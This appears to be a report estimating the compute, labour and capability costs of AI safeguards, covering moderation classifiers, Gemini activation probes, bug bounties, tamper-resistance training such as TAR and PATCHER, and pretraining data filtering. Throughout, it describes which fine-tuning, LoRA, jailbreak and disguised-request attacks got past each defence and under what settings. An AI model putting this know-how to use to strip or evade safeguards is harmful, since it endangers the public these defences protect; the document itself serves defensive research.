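Developers who use OpenAI's API can have text and images checked for harmful content at no charge. According to OpenAI's *Is the Moderation endpoint free to use?*, these checks don't count towards a customer's monthly usage limits, though OpenAI limits how fast a customer can send them. OpenAI still pays for the computation, so the price of zero isn't an estimate of what the checks cost to run. A small business can, however, add basic moderation without paying for its own classifier.

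In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes with prompting a language model to judge each request, which can double the cost of a service if the judge is as capable as the main model. Their chosen probe was more than 10,000 times cheaper than a language-model classifier. Its overall error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite.

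That overall error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on an ordinary harmless prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The weighting makes sense for a service where nearly all requests are harmless, but it understates the gap between the probe and Flash in catching disguised attacks. When another model had rewritten the harmful requests as innocent-looking stories, the probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

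A cascade in which the probe sent its uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although its margin of uncertainty overlaps with Flash's. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. By the formula, escalating 8% of average prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash, so the cheaper result must come from escalating fewer or shorter prompts.

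Long prompts were the main difficulty. Some test prompts contained close to a million tokens, mostly harmless code with a harmful request somewhere in it. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of these attacks, because the harmless text diluted the signal. Training a more complex probe on long prompts solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers instead designed a probe that scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score. It missed 3% of the attacks after training only on short prompts.

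Google has used these findings in probes that now run on the public version of Gemini. The study covered only requests, so its cost figures don't include checking the model's answers.

### What the computing bill leaves out

The percentages above cover computation, or token prices used as a proxy for it. They exclude the cost of paying people to run the safeguards, and using a cheap probe doesn't reduce that cost.

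The cost of human review depends on how many exchanges the classifiers flag. OpenAI suggests that developers use its moderation results to send content to reviewers or to take action on accounts that submit it. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and a reviewer needs five minutes per case (both numbers are invented for illustration). If the classifiers block 0.05% of exchanges, reviewing those 500 cases takes about 42 hours a day, or five full-time staff. If they block 0.38%, the service needs about 40 staff. Reviewing everything the probe escalates, which is 5.5% of exchanges, would take more than 570 people, so the second stage has to be automated.

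Account enforcement requires someone to decide whether a customer with twenty blocked requests is an attacker or a toxicology student, and to handle the appeal if the decision is wrong. The cost depends on how many customers a provider has and how strict it wants to be, so there is no obvious way to express it per token.

Bug bounties are payments to outsiders who find faults. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in the programme for its first prototype, with a maximum of $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it, so they earned about $20 an hour. That is low for skilled work, partly because most of the pay depended on success. In later programmes the maximum rose to between $25,000 and $35,000. These figures exclude the time Anthropic's own staff spent choosing participants, reading reports and running the systems under attack.

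A provider also has to repeat this kind of testing as attacks improve. Anthropic reports that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak in the first generation of its system, and that the reconstruction and obfuscation attacks later led it to redesign the system. Bounty hunters can also find mistakes outside the classifiers. In the first programme, an error in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

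A classifier may need retraining with new examples after a new attack, or with new labels after a policy change. According to OpenAI, developers of traditional classifiers label thousands of examples by hand and have to retrain whenever the policy changes. Safety Reasoner avoids this by reading the policy at every check, which makes each check more expensive for OpenAI but policy changes cheaper. But OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its open reasoning models, so hand-labelling may be worth the expense for the most serious risks.

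Probes need extra upkeep because each one is fitted to the activations of one model. A provider that replaces its main model needs a new probe, but it can keep a separate classifier that reads only text. Training the new probe takes little compute, but the provider also has to set its threshold and repeat the testing.

Latency, the delay before the user gets an answer, depends on the design. A probe adds almost no delay because it can run while the main model is writing. A small input classifier can also run alongside the main model, but a separate output classifier always lags at least one step behind. A cascade delays only the exchanges it escalates. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously. The user gets the answer at once, and the company steps in later if it finds a problem, but the user may already have read the harmful part.

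Checking conversations later also requires storing them. Storage is cheap, because an exchange of 20,000 tokens is around 80 kilobytes of plain text, so a million of them a day would take about 80 gigabytes daily. Protecting private conversations from theft costs more, as does losing customers who don't want the provider to keep them. Protecting privacy also makes training more expensive. Google removed personal information from the user traffic in its datasets, and Anthropic collected harmless examples for its first classifiers from outside contractors, although it had plenty of real conversations.

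## What does it cost to train tamper resistance into a finished model?

A developer can harden a finished model by repeatedly attacking copies of it and adjusting the original until the attacks stop working. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a well-known method of this kind, takes roughly 61,000 gradient computations on a model with 8 billion parameters, which is little compared with pretraining. The larger drawback is that the hardened models are less useful, scoring 10.6 percentage points lower on average on a general knowledge exam. Other methods need less computation because they leave out the long simulated attacks or reuse each one many times.

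### How TAR works

Tamirisa and colleagues published the final version of TAR at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They used it for two purposes: to stop a model from regaining knowledge related to biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and to keep a model refusing harmful requests. Both versions start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. The knowledge version works like this:

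1. **Initial safeguard.** The developer suppresses the dangerous knowledge with a method that doesn't need to resist tampering. Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to turn each token of a dangerous text into a fixed random pattern of activations, while still predicting harmless text normally.
2. **Simulated attack.** The training program fine-tunes the model on dangerous text for K = 64 steps, as an attacker would.
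3. **Tamper-resistance loss.** At several points along the attack, the program tests the partly attacked model on dangerous text that the simulated attacker hasn't seen. It computes a loss, a number that training tries to lower, which is low when the attack is failing.
4. **Retain loss.** The program goes back to the weights from before the attack and tests them on harmless text. This loss rises if the model predicts the text badly, or if its activations drift away from those of the model produced in step 1.
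5. **Update.** The program discards the attacked weights and uses both losses to adjust the starting weights. It then returns to step 2, for a total of 750 updates.

Written as a formula, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise:

λ(TR) × average over attacks of L(TR)(attack(θ)) + λ(retain) × L(retain)(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, L(TR) is the tamper-resistance loss, and L(retain) is the retain loss. The two λ values set how much each loss counts.

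In step 5, TAR computes the gradient (the direction in which to change each weight) at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the starting weights. This is an approximation that treats the attack as a fixed shift, the same from any nearby starting point. An exact update would require tracing how a change in the starting weights affects the loss through all 64 steps of the attack, which isn't practical with billions of weights.

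The program also varies the attacks. For biology it draws on six, which combine three choices of training text with two learning rates.

### Why raise entropy instead of cross-entropy?

An attacker fine-tunes a model by lowering its cross-entropy, which is −log(p) for each token, where p is the probability the model gave the correct next token. The obvious defence is to train the starting weights so that the attacker's cross-entropy stays as high as possible. Henderson and colleagues did this in their earlier work on self-destructing models.

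Tamirisa and colleagues found that maximising the attacker's cross-entropy loss worked badly. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so training to maximise it can become unstable. Even when they capped it, the attacker's loss rose sharply only in the first few steps of the attack and then fell again.

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its maximum entropy is ln(128,256), or about 11.76. At that maximum, the correct token is no more likely than any other, so the attacker's cross-entropy is also about 11.76.

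With entropy as the target, TAR eventually kept the attacker's loss high at all 64 steps. The researchers say they aimed to flatten the loss at a high value, whereas the older approach only raised its starting point. They base this explanation on what they observed in training and don't prove that entropy has to work better.

They also adapted the method of Henderson and colleagues to large language models, using a capped cross-entropy loss. The resulting model scored 49.1% on harmless questions and 50.6% on WMDP biology questions after attack, where a lower WMDP score is better. TAR did better on both, scoring 54.7% and 35.2%. But the methods also differ in other ways, so the choice of loss may not explain the whole gap.

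For refusals, TAR uses a different tamper-resistance loss, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is low when the model assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer. The simulated attacker trains the model on harmful answers, and TAR adjusts the starting weights so that refusals remain more likely after that training.

### Counting the work

A gradient computation is one forward and one backward pass on a batch of text. Tamirisa and colleagues save time by measuring the tamper-resistance loss at only some of the attack steps, "for example every 4". At that interval, one update takes:

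- 64 gradient computations for the simulated attack;
- 16 for the tamper-resistance loss;
- 1 for the retain loss.

Each update takes 81 gradient computations, so 750 updates take 60,750. This total is calculated from the published settings because the researchers don't report one. If the program measured the loss at every attack step, the total would be about 97,000. The refusal version used 100 updates, or about 8,100 gradient computations.

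Tamirisa and colleagues also save computation by running one 64-step attack and treating each point along it as the end of a shorter attack. TAR is meant to resist attacks of many lengths, and simulating a separate attack for each length from 1 to 64 steps would take 2,080 attack steps per update.

Longer simulated attacks give better protection. The researchers tried attacks of K = 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and found that the attacker's loss stayed high for longer as K increased. By the same count, an update with K = 8 takes 11 gradient computations, so training with 64 steps takes about seven times as much computation as training with 8.

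The settings also allow a rough estimate in FLOPs. Each attack step used 64 passages, and the researchers limited some of their biology texts to 256 tokens per passage. If every batch was that size, one gradient computation covered about 16,000 tokens and the whole run about 1 billion. By the 6PD rule:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁹) = 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs

For a model pretrained on 500 billion tokens, this would add about 0.2% to the pretraining compute.

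Tamirisa and colleagues trained on eight Nvidia A100 processors with 80 GB of memory each, but don't say how long it took. If we assume each processor ran at 120 trillion FLOPs per second, a little under 40% of its rated maximum, the run would have taken about 14 hours. The real time was probably longer, because the program also had to move a lot of data.

#### Memory

TAR needed special measures to fit in the 640 GB of memory on eight A100s. An optimiser, the part of the program that updates the weights, usually stores extra numbers for each weight. At two four-byte numbers per weight, that is 64 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters. TAR needs one optimiser for the simulated attacker and another for the defender. The researchers moved the defender's optimiser to the computer's main memory before each simulated attack, which frees memory on the A100s but takes time.

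The tamper-resistance loss also caused a memory problem. In a small model, a program can compute the loss at many points and then do one backward pass for all of them, but it has to store the intermediate results from every point until then. That would have taken too much memory, so TAR does a backward pass at each point and keeps a running total of the gradients.

Tamirisa and colleagues list scaling to larger models as an open problem. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that attempts to reproduce TAR repeatedly ran out of memory even at the original size, on Llama-3-8B, so it used the published model instead.

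#### Failed versions

The 60,750 gradient computations cover one run with settings that work. An earlier version of TAR was weak against attacks that switch between harmless and dangerous text. When the researchers added such an attack to the training, the average WMDP biology score after attack fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. For the switching attacks alone, the score fell from 58.7% to 29.7%.

This is encouraging because a developer can fix a known weakness. But each fix has to be made before release and requires another training run and another round of testing. The total cost therefore includes every version the developer tries, so ten versions means paying for ten runs even if only one is used.

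### What the hardened model loses

Tamirisa and colleagues measured usefulness with the parts of MMLU unrelated to the blocked subject. They measured resistance with WMDP, on which guessing scores 25%, and averaged the results over 26 attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other subjects.

| Blocked subject | Harmless questions: original model | Harmless questions: TAR | WMDP: original model | WMDP: TAR after attack |
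|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3% | 54.7% | 70.5% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 68.2% | 56.5% | 47.8% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% | 60.7% | 46.4% | 28.6% |

A fall from 67.3% to 54.7% is a large loss for users who have no interest in biology, and they could download a different model or keep using an older one instead.

The developer can choose a milder version by lowering λ(TR), the weight on the tamper-resistance loss. For biology, the researchers compared two values:

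| Setting | Harmless questions | WMDP biology after attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% |
| λ(TR) = 1 | 62.5% | 39.9% |
| λ(TR) = 4 | 54.7% | 35.2% |

A low tamper-resistance weight, λ(TR), provides most of the benefit. With λ(TR) = 1, the model loses 4.8 points on harmless questions and the attackers' average score falls by 30.6 points. Raising the weight to 4 lowers the model's score by another 7.8 points and the attackers' score by only 4.7 more. The researchers used the higher weight for their main biology results, but many developers would probably prefer the lower one.

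The initial safeguard alone lowered the score on harmless questions by 7.6 points and gave little protection against tampering, since attackers still reached 61.6% on WMDP biology. Training against simulated attacks alone lowered the score on harmless questions by 4.8 points and held attackers to 35.5% on WMDP biology, almost as low as the full method. But without the initial safeguard, the model scored 47.3% on WMDP biology before anyone attacked it. A developer therefore needs the first stage to block ordinary users and the second to block tampering. Together they lowered the score on harmless questions by 12.6 points, close to the sum of the two separate losses.

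A better initial safeguard might therefore make TAR much less damaging. RMU, an older method for suppressing knowledge, lowered the score on harmless questions by only 1.5 points in the same tests and left the model with 31.2% on WMDP biology before any attack. It is not known whether TAR's simulated attacks would work as well with RMU as the initial safeguard.

The refusal version did less well. After attack, the model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the original. Its conversation score on MT-Bench, graded out of 10 by another language model, fell from 8.1 to 6.3. It was also easier to jailbreak before any tampering, with the success rate rising from 14.7% to 31.4%, so the protected model would be less safe with ordinary users who have no technical skill. Tamirisa and colleagues say that resistance to jailbreaks wasn't their priority here, and suggest combining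 TAR with a stronger initial safeguard.

### How much resistance the training buys

Tamirisa and colleagues claimed in their 2024 preprint that TAR withstood attacks of up to 5,000 steps. They later found two mistakes and made a much smaller claim in the ICLR version.

One mistake was that the supposedly harmless text the researchers used to preserve the model's abilities contained a significant amount of the material they were trying to block. As a result, some prompts could still draw out the blocked knowledge without any tampering. The researchers cleaned the data and trained new models, which did not have this weakness.

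The other was in the software that shuffled the training examples. It ignored the random seeds the researchers had set and used a default, so the test attacks used example orders that had already appeared in TAR's training. With properly random orders, the results at 1,000 steps varied from one attack to the next. Tamirisa and colleagues now claim consistent resistance for about 500 steps, still far more than the 64 they simulated. With LLMU, another older method for removing knowledge, the attacker's loss fell far enough in under 20 steps to recover the knowledge.

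The averages also hide some successful attacks. The results for biology varied widely:

- Most attacks that fine-tuned all the weights at the learning rates used in TAR's training left the model at 24% to 30%, close to guessing.
- Attacks with a learning rate ten times lower than the lowest in training reached 60% and 61%.
- Attacks with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, reached 62% and 68%.

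The original model scored 70.5%, so the best LoRA attack recovered nearly all of the lost performance. LoRA also takes less compute than most fine-tuning methods, so an attacker would probably try it early. An average over 26 attacks helps compare defences, but an attacker needs only one that works. Outside researchers have also tested TAR and found less favourable results.

### When harmless fine-tuning goes wrong

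A hardened model can still learn harmless subjects. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their biology model on economics texts, its score on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

This was an easy test, though, because the learning rate was low (2 × 10⁻⁶) and economics has very little in common with the blocked subject. Two of the biology attacks had succeeded at the same learning rate.

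The researchers warn that fine-tuning could damage the model if the user's data contain blocked material. When TAR stops an attack, the attacked model also does badly on harmless questions. This is because TAR prepares the weights so that training on blocked material pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability, and nothing in the method confines this effect to one subject. The researchers consider the damage acceptable in an attack, because preserving the model's abilities is then the attacker's responsibility.

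But an honest user may set off the same reaction by accident. To build the biology version, Tamirisa and colleagues used a language model to pick out web and reference texts on "cellular biology". They treated these texts, along with a general collection of biology questions and answers, as material to block. A medical school or drug company could easily have similar text in its own data. It might pay for a fine-tuning run, get back a model that writes nonsense, and not know why.

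A developer could reduce this risk by blocking a narrower set of texts, but deciding what is dangerous would then take more expert labour. The developer could also publish a tool that checks a dataset for blocked material, but attackers could easily use it to learn what was removed.

Other defences cause this kind of damage on purpose. Hossain and colleagues describe self-degraded defence, which trains a model to answer harmful requests fluently but irrelevantly, so that later training on harmful data also makes the model worse in general. It needs no simulated attacks, so it should take less compute to train than TAR.

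### Cheaper methods

The cheapest defences train the model once on fixed data, without simulating an attacker.

**Circuit breaking** compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. On harmful text, it pushes the model's activations to be as unrelated as possible to the copy's, so that the output becomes incoherent when the model starts to produce something dangerous. Each step needs an ordinary gradient computation plus a forward pass through the frozen copy. By the rules of thumb for FLOPs, that is about 8P operations per token, a third more than ordinary fine-tuning.

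In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, circuit breaking cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 14.7% to 1.4% and lowered the MT-Bench score by only 0.1. But after fine-tuning attacks, the circuit-broken model complied with 84.8% of harmful requests, more than the unprotected model did. Circuit breaking is therefore worthwhile for a developer worried about jailbreaks, but it doesn't stop someone who can train the weights.

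RMU works similarly on dangerous knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues ran it for 250 steps, so even at three gradient computations per step, it took about 1% as much computation as TAR. Attackers brought the RMU-trained model's WMDP biology score back to 64.9%.

**Representation noising** (RepNoise) trains the model so that its activations on harmful text look like random noise, which is meant to leave an attacker nothing to recover. It also doesn't simulate an attack during training. In the same tests, a RepNoise model complied with 74.5% of harmful requests after attack. That model was based on the older Llama 2, so the figure isn't directly comparable with TAR's 63.9%.

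**Latent adversarial training** simulates an attacker that changes the model's activations but not its weights. The training program takes a few small steps to find the change in activations that makes the model behave worst, then trains the model to behave well despite it. With n such steps, one update takes about n + 1 gradient computations, or six if n is five. The method is mainly a defence against jailbreaks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* reports that it reduced the success rate of PAIR, in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another, from 95.5% to 55.0%.

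#### Vaccine and Booster

Vaccine and Booster add a very short simulated attack to ordinary refusal training.

Harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's embeddings, the internal numbers that represent each piece of text. The Vaccine method finds the small shift that would most weaken the model's refusals, then trains the model to refuse despite it. This takes two gradient computations per update, one to find the shift and one to train against it. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a variant called T-Vaccine saves memory by doing this only in the layers that matter most for safety.

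Booster simulates a single step of harmful fine-tuning. If h(θ) is the model's loss on harmful answers and θ′ is the weights after that step, Booster adds this penalty to the normal refusal loss:

λ × [h(θ) − h(θ′)]

The term in brackets is how much the attacker gains from one step, so lowering it makes each step of an attack less effective. Booster needs three gradient computations, one for the refusals and two for the harmful text.

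The two methods can be combined. The combined version in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) takes about four forward and backward passes per update, compared with one for ordinary refusal training, and needs little extra memory.

Vaccine and Booster mainly suit API providers, which control the fine-tuning settings. *Antibody* warns that such defences may fail against attacks that use many training steps or high learning rates.

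#### PATCHER

TAR simulates a new attack for every update, while PATCHER, the method proposed in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, uses each attack many times.

It first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps and records how far each weight has moved. This list of changes is the attack vector, δ. The program then trains the original model on refusals for 1,000 steps, with the loss:

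α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

L is the loss on refusals. α is 0.5, so half of the loss comes from the model as it is and half from the model with the attack's changes added. After 1,000 steps, the program simulates a new attack, and repeats the cycle 15 times.

Each of the 1,000 defence steps needs two gradient computations, one with δ and one without. The total is 15 × (300 + 2,000) = 34,500 gradient computations. Simulating a fresh 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defence steps would take 4.5 million for the attacks alone.

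### Measured training costs

The PATCHER paper also timed several defences under the same conditions, so its figures are the most useful for comparison. Its main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The table's last column gives the share of harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, that the model answered after an attack fine-tuned all its weights for 2,000 steps.

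| Method | Training time (hours) | Memory (GB) | Harmful requests answered after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.00 | 35.0 | 56.0% |
| Vaccine | 1.33 | 35.5 | 72.6% |
| Booster | 3.32 | 54.3 | 57.4% |
| TAR (reduced version) | 2.50 | 70.6 | 91.2% |
| PATCHER, one stage at a time | 2.25 | 44.1 | 18.2% |
| PATCHER, both stages in parallel | 1.55 | 91.0 | 19.0% |

Training hours depend on the hardware, so the ratios between them are more informative. For PATCHER and Booster, these ratios closely match the ratios of gradient computations. PATCHER needs 34,500 gradient computations, 2.3 times the 15,000 for ordinary refusal training, and took 2.25 times as long. Booster needs three times as many as ordinary refusal training and took 3.3 times as long. Vaccine needs twice as many but took less than twice as long.

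TAR training took 2.5 hours, although its 250 updates (20,250 gradient computations by the count above) should have taken 1.35 hours at the speed of ordinary refusal training. Each DPO calculation has to process both a refusal and a harmful answer, and the program has to set up a new simulated attacker for every update. If the overhead is similar for larger models, the estimate of 14 hours for the full biology version should be closer to 26 hours.

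TAR's poor result in the last column is probably due more to the reduced version than to the method. The researchers used batches of 4 examples, where Tamirisa and colleagues used 64, so even with more updates, the model trained on about a sixth as much text as in the original refusal recipe. When they tested the published TAR model based on Llama-3-8B, it answered 80.8% of the AdvBench requests after attack, compared with 90.7% for ordinary refusal training. But it still did worse than ordinary training on one of the two other test sets.

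Running PATCHER's two stages in parallel takes less time but doesn't lower the cost. The attack and the defence run on separate processors, so a 1.55-hour run uses at least 3.1 processor-hours. The slower version uses 2.25 if it runs on one processor.

A developer can also increase protection by renewing the attack vector more often. Using each vector for 500 steps instead of 1,000 reduced the share of AdvBench requests answered after attack from 18.2% to 11.0%. With the same total number of defence steps, this would take 39,000 gradient computations, an increase of 13%. Renewing the vector every 200 steps lowered the share only to 8.8% and would take 52,500 computations.

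PATCHER's 18.2% is for an attack that used the same kind of harmful data as its training. When the attacker used a different dataset, Toxic-DPO, the model answered 71.4% of the requests, hardly better than the 76.1% for ordinary refusal training. LoRA attacks with a higher learning rate raised the overall figure above 60%.

Tamper resistance may also make a model harder for honest users to fine-tune. After full fine-tuning on a mixture that included school maths problems, the PATCHER model solved 29.6% of the test problems. With LoRA it solved only 16.6% to 20.0%. The researchers suspect that a model trained to ignore small changes in its weights also learns less from small harmless ones. This would mostly affect people who use LoRA because they can't afford to fine-tune all the weights.

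The times in the table leave out the search for good settings. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* warns that Vaccine and Booster are sensitive to their settings, and that a poor choice can make training unstable or the defence useless. The PATCHER researchers tried 8 settings for Vaccine and 16 combinations for Booster. If each trial was a full training run, the search took about 11 hours for Vaccine and 53 hours for Booster. Booster would then take about 50 times as long as one ordinary refusal run, and a developer may have to repeat the search for each new model size.

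## What does it cost to keep dangerous knowledge out during pretraining?

*Deep Ignorance* is the best-documented case of pretraining data filtering. Building and running its filter took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. That is about five times the estimate for TAR, but the filtered models scored almost as well as unfiltered ones on general tests. The larger drawbacks are the need for expert-labelled data, the loss of harmless text, and the need for a new pretraining run if the filter turns out to be wrong.

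### A word list, then a small classifier

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to train models that lack the biology covered by WMDP. Most of their training data came from DCLM, a public collection of English web pages, and this part alone contained about 410 million documents. Running a classifier on all of them would have been expensive, so the researchers filtered in two stages:

1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, known as the blocklist. If it finds fewer than two, the document stays in the training data. This cleared 91.58% of the web documents.
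2. ModernBERT-Large, a text classifier with 395 million parameters, reads the remaining documents in chunks and gives each chunk a probability of being dangerous. The filter drops a document if any chunk scores above 0.0105, or about 1%.

To make the blocklist, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extract technical terms from 15,231 of the WMDP papers on dangerous subjects, then check whether each term on its own was relevant to biological risk. They also dropped terms that were common in ordinary biology papers. Searching for the remaining terms is simple enough to run on ordinary CPUs.

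Both stages lean towards removing too much. A chunk that the classifier considers 98% likely to be harmless still gets its document thrown out.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text. The last 50 billion belonged to a final stage called annealing, which used more scientific papers and more examples of questions and instructions. O'Brien and colleagues compared several filters, three of which matter here:

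- The strong filter uses the blocklist alone and drops every document it flags.
- The two-stage filter applies both the blocklist and the classifier to all the data.
- The mixed filter, which the paper calls "weak", uses the blocklist alone for the web text and both stages for the annealing data.

The filtered models also trained on 550 billion tokens, with some text repeated to replace what was removed, so filtering didn't shorten training.

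### The computing bill

The two-stage filter needs the most computation because its classifier has to read flagged documents from the whole dataset. O'Brien and colleagues list five items:

| Job | FLOPs | Share of the filter's total |
|---|---|---|
| Writing extra training examples for the classifier | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 51% |
| Running the classifier on flagged web text | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 26% |
| Labelling web documents with Llama 3.3 70B | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 17% |
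| Running the classifier on flagged annealing data | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 3% |
| Training the classifier | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 2% |
| Total | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | |

One training run took 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs, so the filter added 0.83%. The mixed filter doesn't run the classifier on web text, so it takes only 1.92 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 0.61% of the training run.

About 70% of the computation used for filtering went into preparing the classifier. The expert-labelled documents were almost all scientific papers, but the same facts can also appear online in lectures or exams. The researchers therefore used a language model to rewrite papers in these other forms, which took more computation than any other step. Running the finished classifier took only about 0.25% as much computation as training the model. A developer who could reuse someone else's classifier would need only the computation to run it.

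The percentage should fall for larger models. Let P be the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. From the figures above, the filter's share of the training computation is:

share = (1.84 × 10²⁰ + 1.4 × 10⁸ × D) ÷ (8.32 × P × D)

The first term in the numerator is the compute used to prepare the classifier, and the second is the compute used to run it. Neither depends on P, because the filter processes the same documents whatever the model's size. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same 550 billion tokens, the share would fall to about 0.08%.

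This is an expectation, since O'Brien and colleagues trained only one size of model and say the share may fall. It also assumes that the same filter would be good enough for a larger model. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that larger models learn more from each example, so a few missed documents could do more damage. A developer might then need a better, more expensive classifier.

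#### Processor time

The filter's overhead looks larger when measured in processor-hours. The filtering run used 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours. Training one model took about 15,632 processor-hours, so filtering added roughly 18%.

The two percentages differ because the processors did much less arithmetic per hour while filtering. During training, each processor averaged 558 trillion FLOPs per second. At that speed, the filter's 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOPs would have taken about 130 processor-hours. The processors may have spent much of the filtering time waiting for data, and a better-optimised program could probably have removed some of the difference in speed. But a developer renting the processors by the hour would have paid for all 2,880 processor-hours.

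### What the percentage leaves out

The project's pretraining contract was $476,000 and covered several models. Even if the filter had cost 0.83% of the full amount, that would be less than $4,000. The WMDP material that O'Brien and colleagues reused had cost more than $200,000, about 50 times as much. A developer who wanted to filter a new subject would need new expert labels.

The FLOP count also excludes the blocklist search because it ran on ordinary processors. O'Brien and colleagues consider the search's compute use very small compared with the classifier's.

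The discarded text is a more serious loss. The strong filter removed 8.42% of the web documents, or about 35 million, and 9.36% of the annealing documents. Most of them were probably harmless. When the researchers used both stages and raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5, the filter removed only documents with a chunk more likely dangerous than not, which made up 0.94% of the web documents. If that version is roughly accurate, about nine in ten of the documents the strong filter removed were safe to keep.

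The blocklist includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "immunosuppressive therapies", so a hospital's advice page for transplant patients could easily contain two listed terms. A developer with plenty of web text can replace such pages, but good scientific writing is harder to replace, so the mixed filter filled the gaps in its annealing data with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved.

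Fixing a mistake in the filter can take far more compute than running the filter. A developer may discover only after training that the filter missed an important group of documents. The model will already have learned from them, and starting again would take another 15,632 processor-hours, or about five days on 128 H100s. If the mistake affected only the annealing data, the developer could go back to the end of the web-text stage and repeat the last 50 billion tokens, about an eleventh of the training.

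Small trial runs can reduce this risk. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered data and found that the effects changed predictably with size. A developer could therefore test a filter on a small model first, though a small model may not learn from a few missed documents that a large one would learn from.

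### What the filtered models could still do

Ordinary WMDP scores can be misleading because many of the questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the 405 biology questions that three other models had all answered correctly without being given the question. They also ran a "cloze" test, which leaves out the list of options and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

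| Filter | WMDP biology, harder questions | WMDP biology, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Mixed | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

Filtering barely changed the general scores. The mixed filter's higher average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. If LAMBADA is excluded, the models trained with and without this filter both average about 59%. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, far less than the 12.6-point drop from TAR on a similar test.

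Filtering lowered the models' scores on the cloze test to about chance. On the harder multiple-choice questions, the filtered models still scored 9 or 10 points above chance. They may have learned some of the answers from ordinary biology texts, or they may just be good at ruling out unlikely options.

The unfiltered model also did poorly on this biology, scoring 43.0% on the harder questions, compared with 64.6% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a similar-sized model trained on far more text. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can stop a fairly weak model from learning a subject. It's less clear how well the same filter would work on a model that learns more from the remaining text.

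### How well the protection lasts

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Two of the attacks updated all the weights, and two used LoRA. The filtered models' tenfold advantage was over models protected by circuit breaking, alone or combined with latent adversarial training. The researchers left TAR out of the comparison because they considered it too expensive and fragile.

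Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

Other experiments found different margins. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 85 million biology tokens to undo their lighter filter, about 6.5 times the 13 million needed to undo RMU, the older method of suppressing knowledge after training. Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge from a 1.8-billion-parameter model, where undoing the document filter took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU.

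These results aren't directly comparable. Shilov and colleagues, like Rathi and Radford, measured how long the attacked model took to match an unfiltered model at predicting text on the blocked subject. O'Brien and colleagues used test questions. Medicine is also a much larger subject than the biology in WMDP, and an attacker can easily find medical text. Even so, expecting a tenfold advantage in every subject would be unwise.

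#### Dangerous text in the prompt

Filtered models can still use a dangerous passage if it is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. A model with a web search tool could find such a passage by itself.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helps because it disrupts the processing of dangerous text even when the text comes from the prompt. The combination also resisted prompts with example questions and answers better than filtering alone. But when the researchers first fine-tuned the models on dangerous biology and then put the abstract in the prompt, every defence they tested failed, even the combination.

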